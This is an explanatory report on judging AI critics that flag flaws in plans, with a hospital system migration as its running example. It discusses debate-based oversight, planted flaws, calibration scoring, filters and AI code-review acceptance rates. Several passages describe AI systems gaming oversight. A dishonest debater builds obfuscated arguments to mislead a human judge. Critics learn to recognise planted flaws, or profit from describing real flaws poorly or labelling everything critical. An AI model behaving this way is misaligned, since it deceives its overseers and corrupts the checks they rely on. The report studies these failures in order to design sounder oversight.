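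Demonstrating a flaw can also help the planning model correct its plan, though this helped less than one might expect. When a plan failed, Stechly and colleagues told GPT-4 either that it was wrong or which action had failed first. In Blocksworld, naming the action raised the share of solved puzzles from 60% to 87%. In Mystery Blocksworld and a map-colouring puzzle, it made no real difference. Asking GPT-4 again up to 15 times, without any criticism, solved 68% of the Blocksworld puzzles, so a good part of the gain came from having more guesses and a reliable check.

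If a full test copy costs too much, the critic might simulate the plan instead, but the simulation can be wrong. Ramani and colleagues had models translate each plan into a formal description that a checking program could test. GPT-5's translations were unusable 7% of the time, and the program's verdicts on the rest were right 95.9% of the time. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time when it just read the plan. Some translations passed the check without fully matching what the plan meant. If the hospital rewards the critic for failures in a simulation the critic wrote, it may be rewarding mistakes in the simulation.

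### Planting flaws

Tests confirm the flaws that a critic reports, but they don't show which flaws it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the hospital can plant flaws in a copy of the plan and count how many the critic finds. Suppose Critic C found three real flaws in the plan and finds six of ten planted ones, a recall of 60%. If its recall on real flaws is the same, the plan has about 3/0.6, or 5, real flaws, and Critic C missed about two of them.

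The true number is four, so this estimate is close, but ten planted flaws are too few to make it precise. A critic that finds six out of ten could have a true recall of anywhere from about 26% to 88%, which would put the number of real flaws between 3 and 11. The estimate also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. If the hospital had planted only obvious flaws and C had found all ten, the manager would conclude that no flaws remained.

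The hospital could also pay for planted flaws. A critic that can't tell them from real ones has to search for both to earn the money. But a critic may learn what planted flaws look like, as CriticGPT did when it stopped reporting kinds of error that were rare among its planted bugs. Charging the critic for findings that match no planted flaw would be unfair, because some of those findings describe flaws that were already in the plan.

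Using real mistakes that somebody has since admitted avoids the problem of style. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) took the author-confirmed errors in the SPOT benchmark from retraction notices and a website where scientists discuss published papers. All the papers dated from 2024 or later, which made it less likely that the models had seen the errors in training. A model's finding counted as correct only if it gave the right location and another model agreed that it described the confirmed error.

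OpenAI's o3 had the best scores on SPOT, the 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision given earlier. At that precision, a reader would check about 16 findings for each acknowledged error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision. Every finding that matched no listed error counted as false, so spotting a real but unlisted error lowered a model's precision. Son and colleagues thought such discoveries highly unlikely after experts had read some of the output. Assuming that unlisted findings are false would be much less safe for a plan that nobody else has reviewed.

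The models caught different kinds of errors. Over four attempts, o3 caught 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 caught 44.4% of the duplicated images and under 5% of the errors in equations. A hospital that planted only technical errors, such as wrong field names, would learn little about whether its critic can spot a department left out of the plan.

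Newer models are much better at finding at least one kind of error. In a test by Jayaram and colleagues on the 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% and Google's tool found 89.7%. These figures aren't comparable to o3's 21.1%, which covers every kind of error and comes from a stricter grader. The researchers also don't report precision, although they explain why it matters. If a model lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical one, a person would have to read about 100 possible problems from ten runs to find it.

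Their tool tries to avoid this by dividing a paper into sections, spending more computation on the difficult ones, and removing duplicates and invented references at the end. The only evidence on its false alarms comes from authors who used an earlier version on their own papers before submitting them to two conferences. More than 90% of those who answered a survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can put up with that because they know their own papers well enough to dismiss a wrong comment quickly. The IT manager would need much longer to do this because he or she didn't write the hospital plan.

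### Letting the planning model answer

The planning model may be able to explain why an objection is wrong. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. In the hospital, the planning model would defend the plan against the critic, and the hospital would reward the critic when the judge ruled in the critic's favor. Judging a disputed claim this way would take far less of the judge's time than checking the whole plan.

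The IT manager has less to check because the dispute narrows. Suppose the planning model claims that every drug allergy will carry over. The critic disagrees, so the model splits its claim into one part for allergies in the proper field and one for allergies in free-text notes. The critic disputes the second part. The model points to the step that copies the notes, and the critic points to one patient whose note will end up in an archive that doctors can't search. The manager now only has to check that patient's record. An honest model can defend a true claim at every split, but if the original claim is false, the critic can follow the false part down to something the manager can check.

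The 2018 paper tested this only on simple images of handwritten digits, and its authors described debate in ordinary language as a proposal. Barnes and Christiano later ran debates between people in front of human judges, using physics questions, and found several ways to cheat. Some have fixes that would suit a critic of plans:

- A debater may use a vague word and decide later what it meant. The other side can put questions to a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know what the argument has since turned to. This works only if the debater is an AI model.
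- A debater may drag out the argument by returning to the same point. Choosing which claim to dispute next therefore costs a small part of the debater's score, much as a deposit makes weak findings unprofitable.

They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it has factors. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number X and claim that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number.

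Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would fool a judge. Their physics debates were more worrying, because they could construct a misleading argument of this kind for every question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses a smaller claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. A debater who defends a wrong answer with ten such claims relies on about five false ones without knowing which they are.

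In the hospital, the planning model might claim that the move will fit into one night and support this with 200 time estimates, one for each task. The critic has read about many such moves and is confident that this one will run over, but every estimate looks reasonable. If one estimate is badly wrong, an IT manager who checks ten at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If 20 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 66%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on such an argument only if it is small enough to search, or if it would take many errors to make it wrong.

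An honest argument can look the same. Even if all the estimates are sound, a dishonest critic can say that one of them must be wrong and that it can't tell which. Rewarding that objection encourages every critic to make it about every long plan, but if it goes unrewarded, a critic with good general judgement gets nothing for a correct warning. An experienced engineer may be right to be 90% sure that the move will run over, yet be unable to prove it in steps the manager can follow.

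The original theory of debate assumed an honest debater who could carry out an astronomically long calculation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents mathematical designs for debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against a dishonest side that works far longer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses obfuscated arguments. The critic gives each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to name the false one. In the hospital example, it might give each of the 200 estimates a 99.5% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all 200 are right. To win, the planning model would have to show that the critic's figure for some particular estimate was wrong, which it can't do if it can't tell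 the estimates apart either. This result is about idealised debaters, and doesn't establish whether a real model can give sensible probabilities for 200 tasks in a hospital move. Small errors in those probabilities would matter, since raising each from 99.5% to 99.9% would raise the chance that all the estimates are right from 37% to 82%.

Experiments with judges have been mostly encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) supports the method, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they already believe. That should help an honest critic that has found a real flaw, but it would equally help one that sincerely believes a false alarm, so the judge still needs evidence to check, such as the patient's record.

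### Paying after the move

The hospital could also record each forecast, carry out the plan and pay for the forecasts that come true. This avoids arguments about plausibility, but it works only for findings that the manager ignored.

| | Findings | Real flaws | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager changes the plan | 60 | 54 | Nothing, because the failure can no longer happen |
| Manager leaves the plan alone | 40 | 4 | Which four were real |

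The critics found 58 real flaws, but paying them after the plan is carried out would reward them for only four. Judged by outcomes alone, 10% of their findings would seem right, when 58% are. The critics look worse when the manager is better at recognising real flaws. A critic trained on these payments would gain by describing a real flaw so badly that the manager ignored it.

Rare failures also make it hard to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Suppose the new system has a 5% chance of failing on the night. If the manager leaves out a way back, nothing goes wrong 95% of the time, and the critic who objected seems to have raised a false alarm. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem in their debates. If the honest probability is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whichever figure looks more accurate will prefer the dishonest one 98% of the time.

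One way to reward critics is a scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For example, the critic and the planning model can each be scored by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Say a hospital is moving to a new system, and the critic puts the chance of failure at 5% while the planning model puts it at 0.1%. If the system works, the planning model scores 0.05 points more than the critic. If it fails, the critic scores 3.9 points more. Over 100 moves with five failures, the critic would gain about 20 points on the failures and lose about 5 on the rest. A supplier that moves hundreds of hospitals to the same system could reward critics this way, but a hospital that moves once would learn almost nothing from the critic's score.

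The hospital could deliberately create the missing evidence for harmless flaws. It might pick one in ten of the minor findings at random, leave those parts of the plan unchanged and pay ten times the usual reward for any that prove right. A critic with a 40% chance of being right about a $50 finding would then have a 4% chance of getting $500, or $20 on average, the same as if the hospital checked every finding and paid $50 for each correct one. The random choice also removes the reward for being unconvincing, because the manager's opinion no longer decides which findings are tested.

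Nobody should do this with the drug allergies. Staff could instead run the old and new systems side by side for a week and compare the records, which would reveal the missing allergies and wrongly merged patients before anyone relied on the new system. But the old system would still be running on the night of the move, so the critic who warned that the plan had no way to return to it would again have no failure to cite as evidence.

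## How reviewers adjust their trust in critics who over-flag

So far, this report has assumed that a false alarm wastes a fixed amount of the hospital's time. A false alarm can also change how the IT manager responds to the critic's next finding, and what the manager concludes when the critic finds nothing. Researchers have studied these reactions in people who monitor machines, doctors who receive drug warnings and programmers who receive AI comments on their code.

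### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to do nothing when it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often an alarm is right, which for a critic is its precision. Reliance should depend on how often silence is right, so misses should reduce it but false alarms shouldn't. If a critic raises thirty false alarms but never misses a flaw, the IT manager should doubt each finding and still trust a clean report completely.

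People don't keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students pressed a key when the gauge's reading left a safe range, which took some mental arithmetic to judge. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, and the reading left the range in 40 of them. Three of the four groups had a spoken alert to help, and the researchers told them in advance whether it would make mistakes and of which kind.

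| Alert | Failures it caught, out of 40 | False alarms in the other 40 trials | Average time to respond to a failure | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 131 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 98 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 seconds | 243 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 seconds | 182 |

(The text of the study gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, but it also says that the perfect alert helped, so they appear to be swapped.)

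The alert prone to false alarms and the alert prone to misses were each right in 48 of the 80 trials. But students whose alert gave false alarms responded more slowly than students with no alert, and were worse at telling failures from normal readings. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, probably because they double-checked the gauge, while the group with the perfect alert took 0.41 seconds. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students with the miss-prone alert overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

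The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alert was silent. Their tracking suffered even before any alert sounded, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. In an earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while they flew a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes to the instruments and away from their other tasks.

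One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A student could see at once that an alert was wrong, but might not discover a miss until the trial ended. Another possible reason is that 72 alerts interrupted the students more than 8 did, whatever they thought of the system. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, it applies strongly to plans, because the IT manager discovers a false alarm after half an hour of checking but a missed flaw only after the move. The manager's trust would then mostly reflect false alarms.

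The results may not fully carry over to plans. Each group had about eight students, so the difference in tracking between the two faulty alerts could be chance. A student could also catch a missed failure by reading the gauge, but the IT manager can't find a forgotten database by glancing at the plan. A critic that misses most flaws would therefore do more harm in the hospital than the miss-prone alert did in the laboratory. Critic A would also frustrate a reviewer much more than the false-alarm-prone system would, because only 7.5% of its flags are right, compared with 56% of that system's alerts.

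### How often doctors override drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug by computer, a hospital's system may warn that it interacts badly with another drug the patient takes, and the doctor can cancel the order or override the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 such warnings on 92,272 orders at one hospital, and doctors overrode 92% of the warnings. Early studies it cites found override rates of 58%, 88% and 95%, and recent ones found 91%, 94% and 96%.

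Much of the advice is poor, so these rates don't show that doctors ignore good advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 medication warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant when checked against the patients' records. The researchers chose warnings about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all warnings was probably higher.

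Suppose 73 of 1,000 warnings are relevant. A doctor who acts on exactly those 73 and a doctor who stops reading and acts on 73 at random both override 92.7% of the warnings, but the second catches only about 5 of the relevant ones. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to look at the warnings they overrode. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed research on how common overrides were and whether they were appropriate.

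Some evidence suggests that doctors still distinguish between warnings even when they override most of them. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 warnings in an emergency department, of which doctors overrode 63.8%. The rate fell from 68.6% for the least sick patients to 57.1% for the sickest, and a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Senior doctors overrode fewer warnings (55.9%) than trainees (64.2%).

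### How often developers act on AI comments

Software developers dismiss most AI comments in some studies and accept most in others, partly because researchers define acceptance differently. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, checked whether later code changes addressed at least one specific point in a comment. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, counted how often projects adopted a reviewer's suggested code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) used the labels that developers at one company gave to 1,408 comments.

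| Source | What counts as acceptance | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later code dealt with at least one point | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The project adopted the suggested code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | A developer labelled the comment "Resolved" | 73.8% | not measured |

Some of the low figures reflect poor tools. Sun and colleagues studied sixteen tools in early 2025, many of which used models that are now old. The most popular tool attached one comment to each changed file, and 40% of its comments contained no specific suggestion. Projects acted on at most 4.2% of the comments from tools that reviewed whole files, compared with 6.5% to 19.2% from tools that pointed to particular lines. Zhong and colleagues used conversations up to November 2025 and still found a large gap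 between AI and human reviewers. When an AI reviewer started a conversation, it ended with that first comment 85% to 87% of the time.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, the share of comments labelled "Resolved" may overstate how many flaws developers fixed. The company required developers to close every comment, and some may have chosen that label just to clear the comment. The share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

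*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of a comment that looks resolved while the flaw remains. A reviewer reports that a program accepts an order for −3 items. The programmer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated, but the program still accepts the order. The programmer then blocks negative numbers, later blocks zero too, and finally breaks that fix by editing another part of the program. In Alenezi's artificial test histories, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. The tests used small programs written for the study, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real developers are misled.

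#### Which comments developers accept

Acceptance also varies with the type of comment. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers on open-source projects acted on about 67% of AI comments about faulty behaviour and about 74% of comments about documentation, naming, structure and similar matters. The rate was highest, at 84%, for comments with no explanation, but most of those concerned documentation, appearance or names, which need little explaining.

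Company figures suggest that developers can act on minor comments without valuing them, since even a five-second fix to a variable name can be an unwelcome interruption. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes the AI reviewer at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Developers there gave poor ratings to comments on readability, style and minor logging, and good ratings to comments on incorrect results and missing error handling.

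Comments in long lists also seem to be weaker. *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 7,416 automated comments on 4,532 changes proposed by AI agents. Changes with more comments took longer to settle, and their comments were of lower average quality. The size or difficulty of the changes might explain both patterns.

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, blame noise for abandoned work. Projects accepted 45% of the AI-written changes that only automated reviewers had commented on, compared with 68% of those that only people had commented on. In 60% of the 98 abandoned changes with only automated reviews, fewer than a third of the comments raised an important issue, which the researchers judged mainly by keywords. But they didn't measure noise in the comments on accepted changes, which might have been just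 as high. People may also not bother to comment on changes they don't want, which could help explain the gap in acceptance rates.

### Keeping a track record

A reviewer can replace a general feeling about a critic with a count. Suppose the IT manager has no idea how good a critic is and treats every precision from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After checking n findings, of which k were material flaws, the manager's best estimate of the critic's precision is

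(k + 1) / (n + 2)

With no checks, this gives 50%. The estimate then moves towards the observed share as the record grows.

| Record | Estimated precision | Chance that the true precision is below the 7% break-even | Expected gain from checking one more finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 material flaws in 20 findings | 14% | 19% | 1.4 hours |
| 3 material flaws in 6 findings | 50% | Under 0.1% | 9 hours |

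The gains assume, as before, that a caught flaw saves 20 hours, a check takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another hour. Both critics' flags are worth checking, but a manager with time for six checks should spend them all on the critic with 3 real flaws in 6 flags. If each check requires a four-hour trial run, the break-even precision rises to 24%, and the manager should stop checking the critic with 2 real flaws in 20 flags.

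Starting at 50% is generous to an unknown critic. A manager who has already dealt with twenty similar critics could start from their average instead, and a newcomer would then need a better record to earn the same attention.

#### When the reviewer stops looking

The estimate changes only when the manager checks a finding. If a critic's first thirteen findings are all useless, the estimate falls to 1/15, or 6.7%. This is below the break-even point, so the manager stops checking and the estimate stays at 6.7% permanently.

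The critic may have been unlucky. If 15% of its findings are material flaws, there is still a 12% chance that none of the first thirteen is, and the manager would then drop a critic worth reading. The manager keeps checking a bad critic that has a lucky start, and soon finds out that it is bad. The mistakes that last are therefore the cases where the manager drops a good critic.

Critics can also improve. Reports to curl got better in early 2026, when researchers got better AI tools, and a team that had stopped reading them in 2025 wouldn't have noticed the change.

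To avoid this trap, the manager can keep checking a random sample. If the distrusted critic sends 40 findings per plan and the manager checks one in ten, that takes two hours. At a true precision of 5%, the manager loses a net 27 minutes per check on average, or 1.8 hours per plan. If a new version of the critic has a precision of 50%, the manager has a 94% chance of finding a material flaw in at least one of the four checks, and can then start reading the rest.

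The manager has to check a random sample of findings, because checking only the most plausible ones shows how often those are right and nothing about the rest. Starting a new record when the underlying model changes also helps. If a critic with an old record of 5 valid findings in 100 improves to 50%, the estimate of its accuracy takes about 78 more checks to reach 25%. With a new record, the estimate starts at 50%.

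Sampling misses most of the flaws in the unread findings. If 3 of the 40 findings are material, checking four at random finds 0.3 of them on average. The manager can use the sample only to decide when to start reading again. Sampling also keeps some incentive for the critic, especially if the hospital multiplies the reward by ten to make up for checking one finding in ten. The case for sampling is arithmetic, and a manager under pressure may find it hard to spend two hours on findings that will probably be worthless.

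### Real but not serious

One count of material flaws can hide why a critic fails. Consider two critics that each sent 20 findings, 2 of which were material.

| | Real flaws | Serious ones among them | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic D | 18 | 2 | Believe the findings, but sort them by importance |
| Critic E | 2 | 2 | Ask for proof, and take the finding seriously if it holds up |

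D and E both score 14% on a single record. If the manager keeps one record of whether findings are real and another of whether they are serious, D scores 86% on the first and 15% on the second, while E scores 14% and 75%. The manager can often dismiss D's findings at a glance, since a misnumbered step needs no investigation. For E, a demonstration in the test copy would save the most time.

Like D's, curl's batch of scanner reports mostly described real problems, but few were vulnerabilities. Roy Choudhary and colleagues likewise separate invented problems from real ones that don't matter in context, such as slow code that rarely runs. They count both as false positives because developers stop paying attention in either case.

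The record for seriousness is less reliable than the record for correctness, because experts disagree more about importance than about correctness. If the manager underrates a type of flaw, a critic who is good at finding it will look like D on the record, and the manager will skim its findings and miss some that matter. A colleague in another department could test for this by judging a few findings independently.

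### Scoring a critic's stated confidence

A critic can also attach a probability to each finding. The manager can then check the findings and compare those probabilities with the results.

| Critic's stated chance that the finding is material | Findings | Material flaws | Manager's estimate for the next such finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10% | 30 | 1 | 6% |

The critic is overconfident, but its probabilities still sort the findings well. The manager can treat "80%" as 50% and check only the findings with that rating. The others each have a 6% chance of being a material flaw, just below the break-even point for checking. Skipping them saves 15 hours and misses one of the six material flaws, which is worthwhile unless that flaw is the missing drug allergies.

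To encourage honest probabilities, the hospital can score each one by its squared distance from the result, counting a material flaw as 1 and anything else as 0. Lower scores are better. For the ten findings in the first row, saying 80% gives an average score of 0.34 (half of the gaps are 0.2 and half are 0.8), while saying 50% gives 0.25, so the critic does better by admitting its doubts. It can also score well by sending hundreds of typos and honestly giving each a 1% chance of being material, but then the manager knows to skip them.

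At Uber, a second model, rather than the critic itself, gives each comment a confidence score. Uber hides comments that score below a threshold, which depends on the programming language and the type of problem. It sets the thresholds using developers' ratings and tests on known bugs. Roy Choudhary and colleagues don't report how well the scores match the results, so their paper shows that a company finds such scores useful, but not that the scores are accurate.

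Probabilities have the same problem as track records. If the manager never checks the findings marked 10%, nobody will notice when more than 10% of them start to be real, so the random sample should include them.

### Ranked lists, caps and filters

The manager can ask the critic to list findings in order of importance and record how often each position contains a material flaw. Suppose that over ten plans, the top three positions held 12 material flaws in 30 findings, and the lower positions held 2 in 100. The estimated chance that a finding is material is then about 41% in the top three positions and 3% below them, so the manager should normally stop after the third finding and would miss 2 of the 14 flaws. If the flaws were spread evenly over the list, the ranking would be worthless, and stopping early would miss most of them.

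A cap on findings forces the critic itself to choose which ones to report, and how much useful criticism is lost depends on the critic. In the peer review benchmark, a cap of five removed good findings from GPT-5.4's list without making the list more precise. For a critic like A, whose list is mostly noise, the same cap might remove little of value.

#### A second model as a filter

Many companies now use another model to check findings before a person sees them. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the internet infrastructure company's system. Up to seven AI reviewers examine a proposed change, each checking for a different kind of problem, such as security holes or slow code. A coordinating model then merges duplicates, drops nitpicks and speculative claims, and reads the code when it is unsure. In its first month, the system completed 131,246 reviews and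 reported an average of about 1.2 findings in each. Engineers used an emergency command to override it on only 0.6% of changes, but the system leans towards approval, so most engineers had no reason to override it.

A filter like this can make a noisy critic useful. Suppose it keeps 90% of material flaws and 20% of false alarms. It would then cut Critic A's 40 findings, which include 3 material flaws, to about 10, which would include 2.7 material flaws on average.

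| | Critic A's full list | Critic A's list after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Findings to check | 40 | 10.1 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 27% |
| Net gain if each flaw costs 20 hours | 3 hours | 42 hours |
| Net gain if one of the flaws costs 500 hours | 483 hours | 474 hours |

The filter is clearly worthwhile for ordinary flaws. But if one of the flaws is the missing allergies, the filter's 10% chance of discarding that finding outweighs all the time saved. The hospital could let any finding about harm to patients bypass the filter, but critics would then have a reason to describe every finding that way, as curl's reporters did when they labelled their reports critical. The filter would therefore have to assess the possible harm itself.

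Cloudflare tells its security reviewer not to report theoretical risks that require unlikely conditions, because developers would learn to ignore a flood of them. This filter can also remove flaws that matter. The hospital plan has no way to return to the old system, but that matters only if the new one fails on the night, which might be 5% likely. A model following Cloudflare's instruction could reasonably leave that flaw out.

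Neither Cloudflare nor Uber reports how many real problems its filters discard. Each could estimate this by having people check a random sample of the discarded comments, and a bounty platform could do the same for the reports its software closes. Uber also hides whole categories of comments that developers have disliked. Developers can't rate comments they never see, so a hidden category will keep its low ratings even if a newer model handles it well.

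The filter should also differ from the critic, since models of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. Uber got its best results on known bugs with a model from Anthropic writing the comments and one from OpenAI grading them. It tried a limited set of combinations and chose between them on overall scores, so the results don't show whether mixing companies made the difference.

### Taking a short list as a clean bill

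Once a filter has removed most of the noise, the reviewer may start to put too much trust in work the critic hasn't flagged. Trębacz and colleagues warned that developers already did this with OpenAI's code reviewer. Older computer aids raised the same problem. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes people's apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

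The students with the miss-prone alert mostly avoided this mistake, but the researchers had warned them that the alert would miss failures, and the screen flashed red after each trial they got wrong. The IT manager gets no such signal when a critic overlooks the emergency department's database.

How much a silent critic should reassure the manager depends on its recall. Suppose one plan in five leaves out an important system.

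| Critic's chance of spotting an omitted system | Chance that a system is missing when the critic reports none |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 0% | 20% |

When the last critic reports no flaws, that is no evidence that the plan is sound, even if every flaw it has ever reported was real. Its precision record can't reveal this, because precision only covers the flaws it reported. The manager could test the critic by deliberately leaving things out of plans, but would also need to plant every other kind of flaw that matters.

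Some measures reward silence. In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith evaluate a code reviewer made by OpenHands, a company that builds AI programming agents. They define precision as the share of its suggestions that developers adopted, and give it a perfect score on any change where it makes none. A reviewer that never commented would therefore get a perfect score on every change, though they are right that some changes need only approval. They also measure recall, which would expose such a reviewer, but only against suggestions that somebody made and developers adopted, so it misses any flaw that neither people nor the AI reviewer noticed.

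Uber and Cloudflare describe what their reviewers tend to miss. Uber's sees only the code, so it can't judge the design of the whole system. Cloudflare's can notice that a change affects how other programs connect to a service, but it can't confirm that all of them have been updated. A hospital's critic could attach a similar statement to every report, listing the systems and steps it examined. If the emergency department's database isn't on that list, the IT manager could notice, even when the critic has found nothing wrong.
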